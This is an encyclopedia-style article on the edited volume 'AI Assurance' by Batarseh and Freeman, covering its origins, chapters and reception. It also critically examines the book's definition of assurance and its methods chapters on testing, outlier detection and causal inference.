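# "AI Assurance: Towards Trustworthy, Explainable, Safe, and Ethical AI", edited by Feras A. Batarseh and Laura Freeman

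## How the book was made, what it contains and how it was received

*AI Assurance: Towards Trustworthy, Explainable, Safe, and Ethical AI*, edited by Feras A. Batarseh and Laura Freeman, is a 600-page collection of sixteen chapters on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and justify trust in them. Academic Press, an imprint of the scientific publisher Elsevier, released it on 12 October 2022. Much of the book concerns systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People in the field call such a system a "black box" because even the engineers who build it often cannot trace how it reached a particular output.

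Both editors worked at Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, when the book appeared. Feras A. Batarseh was an associate professor of biological systems engineering and ran a laboratory for AI assurance and its applications. His doctorate is in computer engineering. His biography on Elsevier's Spanish-language page for *AI Assurance* (2022) lists agriculture, water and public policy among his research interests, which partly explains the farming and policy chapters in the last third of the book. Laura Freeman was a research associate professor of statistics and deputy director of the university's National Security Institute. Her research applies experimental methods to security problems, often in systems that combine software with physical machinery.

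### From the call for chapters to the published book

Batarseh and Freeman had a contract with Academic Press before they received any chapters. They recruited contributors through an open call, which the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a cybersecurity research network of Virginia universities, posted as *AI Assurance*. George Mason University circulated the same text as *Call for Book Chapters*. Abstracts of at most 500 words were due by 12 March 2021. The editors promised feedback by 9 April and asked for full chapters by 6 August and final versions, after review, by 1 October. They expected the book to appear in late 2021 or early 2022, but it came out more than half a year late.

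At least two chapters were online as preprints by December 2021, so they describe the field as it stood that year. Citations differ on the book's date. The publisher gives October 2022, but the Texas A&M University library catalogue lists the book as Batarseh and Freeman (2023), *AI assurance*, and several bibliographies use 2023 for single chapters.

The subtitle in the call was "Towards Valid, Explainable, Fair, and Ethical AI". In the published subtitle, "Trustworthy" replaces "Valid" and "Safe" replaces "Fair". Both new terms were already in the editors' list of suggested topics, which had one entry for trustworthy, ethical and fair AI and another for secure and safe AI. Elsevier's description still uses the old wording, offering readers an understanding of how to develop AI "in a valid, explainable, fair and ethical manner". Elsevier and the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative both presented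 the finished book under the new subtitle without commenting on the old one.

### Verification, validation and testing

The chapters rely on the technical sense of "valid" in engineering and on two related terms. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) takes its definitions of all three from older work on software and simulation.

Verification means checking whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions that the developers set at the start of that phase. Validation means checking, during or at the end of development, whether the system satisfies its specified requirements. For testing, Batarseh and colleagues used the much wider definition of an American body that certifies software testers. It covers planning, preparation and evaluation throughout a product's life, and it includes both static work (reading code or documents)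 and dynamic work (running the software). The purposes are to determine that the product meets its requirements, show that it is fit for use, and find defects. On this definition, testing includes both verification and validation.

Suppose a team builds a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month of going home. At the start of the data phase, the team sets the condition that no patient's record may contain anything staff entered after the discharge, because the model will not have that information when doctors use it. Checking the finished dataset against that condition is verification. The hospital also requires the model to flag at least 80% of the patients who do return. Measuring the finished model against that figure is validation. The team can easily pass verification but fail validation, for instance because the records contain too little about how patients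 live at home.

Verification and validation both depend on someone having written down the right conditions and requirements. If the hospital should have required similar accuracy across groups of patients but did not, the model can pass both checks and still serve some of those patients badly. The editors' broader term, assurance, also covers properties such as fairness and explainability.

Batarseh and colleagues also quoted a second pair of definitions, which the US Department of Defense wrote for simulations in 1995. In these, verification compares a model's implementation with its developer's description and specifications, and validation measures how accurately the model represents the real thing. The software definition of validation instead checks a system against a list of requirements. A simulated aircraft could meet every requirement and still fly unlike the real one, so a reader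 who sees a system called "valid" in one of the chapters needs to check which definition the chapter uses.

### Contents and contributors

The editors arranged the chapters in three parts. Part one, on foundations, opens with an introduction to assurance and a chapter on setting goals for ethical AI. Two reviews of existing research follow. The first covers explainable AI (methods that show how a model arrived at its output), and the second is *Bias, Fairness, and Assurance in AI* (Al-Khulaidy Stine and Kavak, 2023). Part one ends with an attempt to estimate the global effects of AI assurance.

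Part two, on pages 185 to 367, covers methods. It begins with *The role of inference in AI* (Gendron and Maduro, 2023), which discusses human decision-making, cognitive bias and model building. Chapter 7, *Outlier Detection using AI* (Sikder and Batarseh, 2021), surveys techniques for finding anomalous data points and sorts them into six families. The next chapter, *AI assurance using causal inference* (Svetovidov, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021), is about cause and effect and uses data on the technology sector of the US economy. A chapter on collecting and cleaning data follows. *Coordination-aware assurance for end-to-end machine learning systems* (Hong-Linh Truong, 2022) then deals with whole systems in operation, including data pipelines and computing infrastructure as well as the trained model.

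The applications in part three take up most of the remaining pages. Two of its six chapters concern farming. One is *Socially Responsible AI Assurance in Precision Agriculture for Farmers and Policymakers* (Posadas, Ogunyiola and Niewolny, 2023). Precision agriculture maps exactly how much of each input, such as fertiliser, a piece of land should receive. *Panopticon implications of ethical AI* (Kuiler and McNeely, 2023) uses health care as its main example. *Recent Advances in Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Engineering Problems* (Kumar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) is the most mathematical of the six, judging by its contents, and its worked case is a supersonic nozzle. The other two chapters are about economic and evidence-based policymaking. The editors had also invited work on energy, defence, transport, education and law, but no chapter title mentions any of these.

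Elsevier's contents page lists chapter titles without authors. The author names in the table for eight chapters come from preprints, university repositories and bibliographies, and the other eight chapters are marked "not listed". The table omits subtitles.

| Part | Chapter | Title | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1 | An introduction to AI assurance | not listed |
| | 2 | Setting the goals for ethical, unbiased, and fair AI | not listed |
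| | 3 | An overview of explainable and interpretable AI | not listed |
| | 4 | Bias, fairness, and assurance in AI | Al-Khulaidy Stine and Kavak |
| | 5 | An evaluation of the potential global impacts of AI assurance | not listed |
| Methods | 6 | The role of inference in AI | Gendron and Maduro |
| | 7 | Outlier detection using AI | Sikder and Batarseh |
| | 8 | AI assurance using causal inference | Svetovidov and colleagues |
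| | 9 | Data collection, wrangling, and pre-processing for AI assurance | not listed |
| | 10 | Coordination-aware assurance for end-to-end machine learning systems | Truong |
| Applications | 11 | Assuring AI methods for economic policymaking | not listed |
| | 12 | Panopticon implications of ethical AI | Kuiler and McNeely |
| | 13 | Recent advances in uncertainty quantification methods for engineering problems | Kumar and colleagues |
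| | 14 | Socially responsible AI assurance in precision agriculture for farmers and policymakers | Posadas and colleagues |
| | 15 | The application of artificial intelligence assurance in precision farming and agricultural economics | not listed |
| | 16 | Bringing dark data to light with AI for evidence-based policymaking | not listed |

The contributors came from universities (five of them in Virginia), industry and the US government, according to the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI researchers write book on trusting artificial intelligence* (2023). Many of them were at Virginia Tech. Batarseh co-wrote chapters 7 and 8 with colleagues there, and Posadas also gave Virginia Tech as an affiliation in *Socially Responsible AI Assurance in Precision Agriculture for Farmers and Policymakers*, a poster with the same title as chapter 14. Contributors also came from outside Virginia. Chapter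 10, for example, is in the research repository of Aalto University in Finland.

The book also has three forewords. The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative described them as testimonies by executives trying to deploy AI in the public sector, and said each section of the book has one, but Elsevier's table of contents lists all three before part one, without names.

The publisher and editors described the readership differently. Elsevier addresses the book to scientists, researchers, practitioners and graduate students in computing, engineering and management information systems. In their call, the editors had hoped for a broader readership, from policymakers at every level of government to general readers with no technical training. Batarseh advised general readers to begin with chapters 1, 2, 5 and 6 before going further into "the inner workings of AI methods". These chapters exclude all the applications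 and both reviews in part one, on explainability and bias. They still include some technical material, since chapter 5 has sections on modelling and results.

### Reception

Jialei Wang of Shining3D Tech and Li Fu of Hangzhou Dianzi University reviewed the book in the journal *AI & Society* in November 2023. Elsevier quotes the review on its Spanish-language page for the book. In the excerpt, they praise the collection's "practical, real-world examples" and its structure, which they say shows how technical, ethical and practical questions are connected. They highly recommend the book to scholars, policymakers and people in industry, and think it could influence how others develop and use AI. The publisher chose the excerpt and cut it in at least one place, so the full review may include criticism that the excerpt doesn't.

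Wang and Fu praised the book for chapters that "build upon one another" and also let readers take up single topics in depth. Judging by the table of contents, the second point is more accurate than the first, since the book looks more like a set of parallel contributions than a sequence. Chapters 3 and 4 cover explainability and bias, which both return as sections of chapter 11, and chapters 14 and 15 both cover assurance in precision farming. Some overlap is normal when authors answer an open call with separate proposals, and it makes the chapters easier to read alone.

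The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative also praised the book, calling it "first-of-its-kind", but both editors are researchers there, and the praise appeared in an announcement, not a review.

There is little evidence of the book's use. In March 2026, more than three years after publication, Aalto University's repository showed 50 downloads of chapter 10 and one citation in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database. This is low, but one specialised chapter is a poor guide to the other fifteen. Surveys such as chapter 7 tend to attract more citations than conceptual proposals, and readers who used the free preprints of chapters 7 and 8 may well have cited those instead of the book.

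Two outside organisations list individual chapters in subject bibliographies. The Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security lists chapter 4, on bias and fairness, near works on criminal justice and automated exam proctoring. The Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, lists chapter 14 in its Just Tech programme's collection. These listings are modest evidence that the chapters were noticed beyond engineering, for their relevance to the social effects of technology, but they do not show influence on anyone's practice.

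## The editors' definition of assurance and their case for new testing methods

The editors define AI assurance twice, in their 2021 survey and in chapter 1 of the book. In the survey, Batarseh and colleagues called it a process that runs through every stage of engineering an AI system and ensures that the system's outcomes are "valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy and explainable to a layman". The outcomes must also be ethical in the setting where the system operates and fair to its users, and the system must learn without bias. Chapter 1 adds resilience against adversaries and robustness within a domain.

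### What each property demands

"Valid" and "verified" refer to the two engineering checks, which cover only what a team has written down. Most of the other properties are reminders of requirements the team might forget.

Unlike the other terms in the definition, "data-driven" describes how a system works, not how well it works. Taken literally, it also means that no knowledge-based system, in which experts write the rules by hand, could meet the definition. But Batarseh and colleagues meant the definition to apply to every kind of AI, and about forty of the papers they reviewed concern knowledge-based systems.

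"Trustworthy", by contrast, seems to give a tester nothing more to check once a system is valid, explainable, ethical, unbiased and fair. "Explainable to a layman" is at least specific, but it sets a high bar for a tool that only specialists use. Batarseh and colleagues conceded that explainability is relative and subjective, and wanted users to help decide what form explanations should take.

The wording on fairness is too narrow because a system can be unfair to people who don't use it, such as the patients whose doctors use a hospital's prediction model. Even once the right group is identified, fairness takes a lot of work to establish. Katell, Polo and colleagues (2024) built an assurance framework and a tool for fairness alone, because most existing approaches concentrate on statistical measures and neglect much of the system's lifecycle.

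Chapter 1 adds resilience and robustness "within a domain" to the definition. Resilience concerns people who deliberately alter an input to fool a model, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The editors had already discussed such attacks in their survey, and the new definition now includes them. Robustness "within a domain" is the more careful addition because it requires a team to state where the system should work. A team building a crop model for Virginia has to make sure it copes with a wet spring there, but doesn't have to promise that it works for rice in Vietnam.

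The book's title includes "Safe", but neither version of the definition does, and no other property guarantees safety. A delivery robot can meet its written requirements, treat everyone alike and still injure a pedestrian if the requirements left out pedestrians. Chapter 2 also quotes the older wording, so anyone relying on that chapter gets a definition that doesn't mention adversaries or robustness.

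### How the 2021 survey scored earlier work

Batarseh and colleagues drew their definition from a review of the literature. They searched for the terms assurance, validation, verification and testing across nine branches of AI, in work from 1985 to 2021. Their sources included journals, conference papers, dissertations and industry white papers. They found more than 200 relevant works and scored each one on ten yes-or-no metrics.

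Two of the metrics give a point for declaring success. One is for reporting successful results, and the other is for stating that the method produced an assured AI system. A paper that does neither can score at most eight, and nearly all the papers that scored eight or more got both points. Another metric gives a point to methods with no obvious limitations, which may penalise authors who are frank about theirs.

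A work's total score can hide how influential or relevant it is, as four examples show. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out research problems that many later safety researchers took up. It scored 3 out of 10, mostly because it poses problems instead of testing a method. D. A. Forster's 2006 thesis, which offers an African theological contribution to validating consciousness in machines, scored 7. So did a 2015 paper by He and colleagues on where to place sensors on a structure. The "modal assurance criterion" in its title measures how closely two patterns of vibration match and has nothing to do with assuring AI. A 2000 article by Gonzalez and Barr on validating and verifying intelligent systems scored 1, the lowest of the four, although the survey credits them with its own definitions of verification and validation.

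| Metric | Amodei and colleagues | Forster | He and colleagues | Gonzalez and Barr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal method | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Declared successful results | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dataset provided | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suits large systems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared an assured system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No obvious limitations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalises to other AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
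| Real-world application | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compared with other methods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Batarseh and colleagues presented the scores as a way to sort a vast literature, and said practitioners struggle to find the best method for their field. The totals are a poor guide for this because they mostly measure whether a paper reports a completed experiment with a favourable result. The survey's conclusion that the most successful methods involved extensive experimentation is partly circular, since several of the metrics give points for experimentation.

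The forecasts are weaker still. Batarseh and colleagues fitted trend lines to the number of papers in eleven categories and expected growth to continue. The p-values for these trends run from 0.15 to 0.97, so none is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The survey is more useful as a catalogue. It records a shift from hand-written expert systems, which dominated until the early 1990s, to systems that learn from data. It ends with the sensible advice to choose assurance methods by the branch of AI, the field of use and the goal. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a later post from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, similarly argues that there is no single way to test AI, because rule-based systems, predictive models and chatbots differ too much.

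### Why ordinary software testing falls short

In chapter 1, the editors base their case for new testing methods on five premises: AI systems learn their logic from data, they behave partly at random, they lack a test oracle (a means of determining the correct output for a given input), their correctness is a statistical score, and nobody can trace their failures to a line of code.

The premise about learned logic holds for machine learning. A tester can read a payroll program, find the branch that handles overtime and write a test for it. A neural network's code is mostly generic arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set during training. Running every line of that code once shows almost nothing about what the model will do, so the training data need testing too. Some researchers also worry about systems that change while in use, but this concern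 applies only to models that keep learning after release, and many organisations freeze a model before they deploy it.

Randomness is the weakest of the five premises. Training usually involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. But once the weights are fixed, a model can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Chatbots often vary their answers because their operators set them to pick each word partly at random, and a tester can often turn that off or repeat the test many times. Engineers have also long tested conventional software that uses randomness, such as simulations that draw random numbers.

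The missing oracle matters much more, because it remains a problem even for a deterministic model. A tester can work out the right salary for a payroll program by hand, but has to wait a month to check a prediction from the hospital's readmission model. If a model recommends treatments, the tester never learns the full answer, because no one sees how the same patient would have fared on the other drug. Past cases with known outcomes are a partial oracle, but they can't be used to check the model's answers for new kinds of patient. Batarseh and colleagues described a similar difficulty in unsupervised learning, where a program looks for groups in data and nobody has defined the correct groups in advance.

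Testers of scientific software also faced this problem decades ago. One of their remedies, metamorphic testing, checks how outputs relate to each other instead of checking each one against a known answer. For instance, rotating a medical scan by one degree should not change the diagnosis. A tester can check that without knowing the correct diagnosis, although a model that is consistently wrong will pass.

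The premise about statistical scores is correct, and an example shows why it matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients return to hospital. A model that always predicts "no" is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate but identifies none of the patients who return. A second model catches 40 of the 50 and raises 60 false alarms. It is right about 930 patients, so it is only 93% accurate, but it is far more useful and meets the hospital's requirement to flag at least 80% of returning patients. A model that always predicts "yes" would also meet that requirement, so the hospital needs a limit on false alarms too.

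Even a sensible score is only an estimate. With 40 successes in 50 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. The second model passed its test, but its true rate may well be below 80%. The tester needs more cases, or a requirement that allows for the uncertainty.

AI failures can be harder to trace than those of conventional software, though the difference is one of degree. When a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a programmer corrects the faulty line and reruns the tests. A model's error may not come from any single part of the model, and retraining to remove it can change the answers to other inputs. But some AI failures come from ordinary faults, such as a script that swaps two columns or reads kilograms as pounds, and a programmer can find those in the usual way.

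Together, the premises show that teams need more than ordinary software testing for the learned part of a system, though they still need ordinary testing for the rest. Batarseh and colleagues recommended several old practices, including testing in small increments and budgeting time and money for it. They also recommended using AI to test AI, which can save labour but doesn't supply an oracle, because someone then has to establish that the testing system is right.

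### Performance and explainability

The editors also describe a trade-off between performance and explainability: the models that predict best are the hardest to explain. Recent evidence suggests that this depends on the data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven standard machine-learning models with seven that a person can read from a set of graphs. They found no strict trade-off across twenty tabular datasets. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tested models that inferred ratings from written reviews. Performance generally rose as interpretability fell, though not always.

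Hospital records often come as tables, so a team predicting readmissions should probably try a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it performs clearly better. The editors' claim is more plausible for text and images.

### Chapter 2 and the choice of ethical goals

Chapter 2, by Antoni Lorente, addresses the demand for ethical outcomes, the hardest part of the definition to test. According to *Antoni Lorente*, a profile on the website of the legal publisher Lexxion, he is a doctoral candidate at King's College London who combines philosophy with work on AI governance. He was also a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded.

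Lorente begins with the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's decisions and behaviour accord with human values. He discusses it through Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Brian Christian. Bostrom is best known for the worry that a highly capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal so effectively that no one could stop it. Russell wants machines to stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Christian has documented similar failures on a smaller scale in systems already in use. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace the concern back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want.

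This leaves open whose values to use and which ethical theory to apply. Lorente sets out three ethical theories and then discusses moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right even when the facts are known. Suppose the hospital can make follow-up calls to only 100 patients. Someone who judges actions by their results would call the patients who would benefit most. Someone who judges by duties and rights may object if this means that patients with sparse records almost never get a call. One could give each theory a weight and pick the option with the best combined score, but the theories have no common unit for adding up the scores.

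This is a harder form of the oracle problem. The hospital will find out in a month whether a patient came back, but no later event will show who should have had the call. Current training methods don't remove the difficulty. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary from their research group, MINT, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three leading strategies: collecting the views of many people, training on human feedback, and training a model to follow written principles. They argue that none gives enough justification, or enough political legitimacy, for a system's answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

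Lorente concludes that assurance is a process and not a goal. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and similarly defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, one that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This makes sense where values and circumstances change. But a hospital still has to decide whether to start using a model, and knowing that assurance is ongoing doesn't help it judge when the evidence is good enough. Batarseh and colleagues had listed "when to stop testing" among their open questions.

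### Assurance as a justified claim

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to make such decisions, and they developed a different idea of assurance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby treat assurance as the justification of a claim. This usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated context.

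For the hospital, the claim might be that the model will flag at least 80% of returning patients on its heart wards over the next year. The test results are evidence. In the argument, the team has to explain why past patients resemble next year's, why the records are reliable, and what will happen if admissions change. A critic can then attack a particular step. For example, if the hospital opened a new heart clinic after the team collected its data, the results may be accurate but fail to support the claim.

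The argument matters because testing alone rarely justifies a strong claim. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million hours, the tester therefore needs about three million failure-free hours. Showing that an airliner meets the standard for catastrophic failures, around one in a billion flight hours, would take more than 340,000 years of testing on a single aircraft. The tester would also need an oracle to recognise each failure.

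For conventional critical systems, engineers fill the gap with a near-complete understanding of how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to assure the AI component itself. The hospital could, for example, have a nurse review every patient with severe heart failure, whatever the model predicts. But a guard may need machine learning too, as a self-driving car's guard usually does to detect other vehicles.

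The editors' approach belongs on the trustworthiness side, and it provides a list of questions to ask, which an assurance case lacks. Without such a list, a team could build a sound case that its model detects 80% of returning patients and never consider whether it misses most of those who speak little English. But the editors' list sets no standard of proof and gives no method for weighing properties against each other, for instance when a fairer model detects fewer patients overall. The two approaches can be combined, and Zhou and Chen (2025) try to do so in *E-LENS* by adapting assurance methods from safety-critical industries to ethical requirements.

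Recent official definitions draw on both sides. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system or organisation. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) keeps that wording and applies it to trustworthiness. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, defines assurance as assessing and communicating whether a system is trustworthy in its 2026 post *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit*. The post names performance, safety, security, fairness, robustness and transparency as dimensions of trustworthiness.

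That list looks like the editors' list with safety added, but its verbs are closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's. The editors define assurance as *ensuring* good outcomes, so an auditor who finds that a model is unfair has not yet assured anything, whereas under the newer definitions the auditor's job is done once the finding is reported. The newer definitions suit a market in which outside firms inspect systems they did not build and cannot repair. But neither the British nor the Partnership on AI definition requires an explicit argument from evidence to verdict, and the 2025 roadmap acknowledges that the technical standards for judging AI systems are still developing, as are the firms that assure such systems.

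## Methods for checking data, models and whole systems

Chapters 3, 4 and 6 to 10 describe how to check for some of the properties in the editors' definition. Their surveys date from around 2021.

### Preparing data and finding outliers

Errors in data carry over into any model trained on that data. According to Batarseh and Freeman's table of contents, chapter 9 compares two ways of preparing data. A team using "extract, transform, load" cleans the data before storing it, while a team using "extract, load, transform" stores the raw data first, which takes more space but lets a tester redo a faulty cleaning step. The chapter ends with provenance and lineage, the records of where a value came from and what has happened to it since. A hospital needs these records to tell whether a nurse measured a patient's blood pressure or a program filled in the value.

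In chapter 7, Sikder and Batarseh survey methods for finding outliers, data points so unlike the rest that a different process may have produced them. An outlier can come from a broken sensor, fraud, a cyberattack or an unusual but real event.

| Family | How it finds outliers | Main weakness in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Fits a distribution or curve and flags points far from it | Copes badly with many variables |
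| Density-based | Flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours | Slow, and sensitive to the number of neighbours chosen |
| Clustering-based | Groups the data and flags points that fit no group well | Designed for grouping, not for finding outliers |
| Distance-based | Flags points far from their nearest neighbours | Misses points that are unusual only for their surroundings |
| Ensemble | Combines the scores of several detectors | Detectors are hard to choose and compare |
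| Learning-based | Trains a model, often a neural network, to recognise normal data | Some versions need a lot of computing |

The best-known density method, the local outlier factor, divides the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. A score near 1 is normal. A score of 5 means the neighbours' surroundings are about five times as dense as the point's own, so the point is suspicious even if its distance from them is small.

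Sikder and Batarseh treat outlier detection as central to assurance because it improves data quality. They also suggest measuring safety and security with the "reconstruction error" of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input and then rebuilds it. The error is high for unusual inputs because the network rebuilds them badly. This makes it useful for flagging such inputs, but it is a poor measure of safety because an attacker who imitates normal readings will produce a low error, and a rare but harmless event may produce a high one.

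Sikder and Batarseh also propose using outlier detection to find bias in data, but careless use can add bias. If only a few patients in a hospital's records speak limited English, a detector may flag them as outliers, and a team that deletes their records will get a model that serves such patients worse. Sikder and Batarseh warn that outliers can carry important information, and they cite one detector designed to be fair. They also acknowledge that it's hard to evaluate a detector when nobody knows which points are true outliers, which is another example of the missing test oracle problem.

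Some of the book's advice is based on little evidence. It recommends non-linear over linear regression for finding outliers because of a single comparison, in which non-linear regression was 93% accurate and linear regression was 63% accurate.

### Explainability, bias and human judgement

According to the table of contents, chapter 3 reviews the field and reports experiments with explainable models. It predates the 2025 comparisons by Kruschel and colleagues and by Atrey and colleagues. In chapter 4, Al-Khulaidy Stine and Kavak cover bias, ethical principles and validation methods.

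In chapter 6, Gendron and Maduro present statistical inference as a way to reduce model builders' cognitive biases. They suggest that more careful modelling may help avoid another "AI winter", a period in which disappointment with AI leads funders to withdraw. Careful inference matters most when a team wants to know what causes an outcome, the subject of chapter 8.

### Causal inference and state technology laws

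Most machine-learning models predict from associations, which may not be causal. Svetovidov and colleagues give the example of a user whose computer freezes whenever they open a web browser. The user blames the browser, but the cause is that other programs have filled the memory. A model that learns from such reports will wrongly predict freezes for people with plenty of free memory. Distinguishing causes from associations matters even more to legislators, because a law is useful only if it changes something.

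Causal inference tries to estimate such changes. Let *Y*₁ be the outcome for a person or state that receives a "treatment", such as a drug or a law, and *Y*₀ the outcome for the same person or state without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ across the population. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, so researchers compare treated and untreated cases that have similar recorded characteristics, *x*. This works only under three assumptions:

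- Ignorability: among cases with the same *x*, treatment is unrelated to the outcomes they would have had with or without it. In practice, *x* has to include everything important that affects both treatment and outcome.
- Common support: cases with any given *x* have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.
- Stable unit treatment value: one case's outcome does not depend on whether other cases receive the treatment.

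Svetovidov and colleagues applied this to US state technology laws. They combined data from the Federal Communications Commission and the Census Bureau into a table with a row for each state and year. Each row gives the state's funds, its population density, whether it issued a technology law that year, and its number of internet users in the year before and the year after. The treatment is yes or no, so a law that pays for rural broadband counts the same as one on data privacy.

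The data included user numbers for only 250 of 400 combinations of state and year. Gaps in 2013 and 2015 were filled by cubic interpolation, which draws a smooth curve through the known values, and gaps in 2017 were filled with the 2016 values. As a result, every law from 2014 or 2016 has filled-in user numbers for both the year before and the year after it. The curve also uses later counts to estimate earlier ones, so the "before" figure for a 2014 law partly reflects what happened after it. A lineage record of the kind chapter 9 discusses would mark these values as filled in.

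Some of the rows they print are shown here, with the change added.

| State and year | Law issued | Users the year before (millions) | Users the year after (millions) | Change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama 2013 | No | 3.03 | 2.96 | −0.07 |
| Alabama 2014 | Yes | 2.87 | 3.21 | +0.34 |
| Alabama 2015 | No | 2.96 | 3.46 | +0.50 |
| Alabama 2016 | Yes | 3.21 | 3.51 | +0.30 |
| Alaska 2016 | No | 0.53 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
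| Arizona 2015 | No | 4.10 | 4.91 | +0.81 |

The rows don't fully match the description. Alabama's figure rises from 3.46 million in 2016 to 3.51 million in 2017, although the 2017 figure should be a copy of the 2016 one. Svetovidov and colleagues also report 300 rows in total, but the printed table has four years for each complete state, which would make 200 rows for fifty states.

Next, they drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their graph, funds and population density affect both the laws and the number of users. The number of past users affects whether a state issues a law, and the law affects the number of future users. They also included unobserved causes but assumed these mattered little.

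Svetovidov and colleagues ran the analysis with DoWhy, a free software library. *DoWhy* (Sharma and Kiciman, 2020) divides causal analysis into four steps: draw the graph, work out whether the data can identify the effect, estimate it, and try to refute the estimate. To estimate the effect, Svetovidov and colleagues used propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a case with certain characteristics receives the treatment. The program pairs each state-year that had a law with one that had a similar score but no law, and vice versa, then averages the differences in internet users. The estimated effect was 828,406 extra users per law.

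### Problems with the estimate

Alaska had about 550,000 internet users, so a law with the estimated average effect would have more than doubled that. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because much larger gains in large states could raise the average. But the estimate implies that if every state issued a law, the US would gain about 41 million users, more than a tenth of its population. In the printed rows, neither of Alabama's laws coincided with even half the estimated gain, and the largest rise, in Arizona, came in a year without a law.

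A likelier explanation is that the estimate partly measures the size of states. The outcome is the number of users, which is higher in populous states. If those states also issue more technology laws, the difference will look like an effect of the laws in any comparison that ignores population. Suppose two states match on everything in the analysis, but one has four million users and the other three million. If only the larger state issues a law and user numbers stay the same in both, the method still gives an effect of one million users.

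Svetovidov and colleagues included population density but not population. Density is a poor substitute, since Rhode Island is much denser than California but has far fewer people. State funds may be a better one. The authors describe these as technology spending, but Alabama's figure of about $24 billion looks more like the whole state budget, which tends to grow with population. Even so, Alaska had almost half of Alabama's funds and less than a fifth of its users.

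The graph adds to the problem. As described, it has past users affecting future users only through the law, with no direct arrow between them, yet the number of people online this year is the best guide to next year's number. Without that arrow, nothing in the graph requires the program to match states on their past users, which would have removed much of the difference in size.

The third assumption is also doubtful, because Alabama counts as untreated in 2015 although its 2014 law was probably still in force. If that law worked, the comparison group benefited from it. A better analysis would use the share of residents online, compare changes instead of totals, and account for older laws.

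### The placebo test

For the refutation step, Svetovidov and colleagues replaced the real record of laws with random values and estimated the effect again. The estimated effect of this "placebo" was 2,876 extra users, with a p-value of 0.47. They concluded that their model was consistent.

The p-value applies only to the placebo test. *Refuting Effect Estimates*, a guide from PyWhy, the project that maintains DoWhy, explains that a random treatment should have an effect of zero and that a p-value below 0.05 indicates a problem with the estimator. With a p-value of 0.47, the placebo effect is compatible with zero, so the method passes. The p-value is not the probability that the laws work, and it doesn't test whether the main estimate, 828,406, differs from zero. That would take a standard error or confidence interval, which the authors don't give.

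The test also can't detect the problem with population. Suppose technology laws have no effect, but populous states pass more of them. The real data will show a large apparent effect. When the program assigns laws at random, large and small states are equally likely to have one, so the apparent effect disappears. The same pattern would appear if the laws worked.

Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy*, say that a placebo test can reveal errors in any part of an analysis, including the choice of causes to adjust for. That seems overstated, because the test substitutes a random treatment, which has no common causes with the outcome for the analyst to miss. But they also stress that no test can fully verify causal assumptions. In one of their simulations, an analyst adjusts for a variable that is actually a step between treatment and outcome. The estimate is precise and close to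 zero, although the treatment has a large effect, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

A different placebo would have been more informative. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, a political science paper, distinguishes tests that alter the treatment, the outcome or the population. Svetovidov and colleagues could have altered the outcome by estimating the "effect" of each law on the number of users in the year before that law. A law can't change the past, so a large effect would have suggested that the method was measuring existing differences between states. They would have had to leave out the years with interpolated values, and the test would still have missed causes that began to matter only after the law.

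More recent work tends to use several checks. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) combines DoWhy's placebo test with two others and treats a failed test as a reason for caution, since the failure doesn't identify what went wrong.

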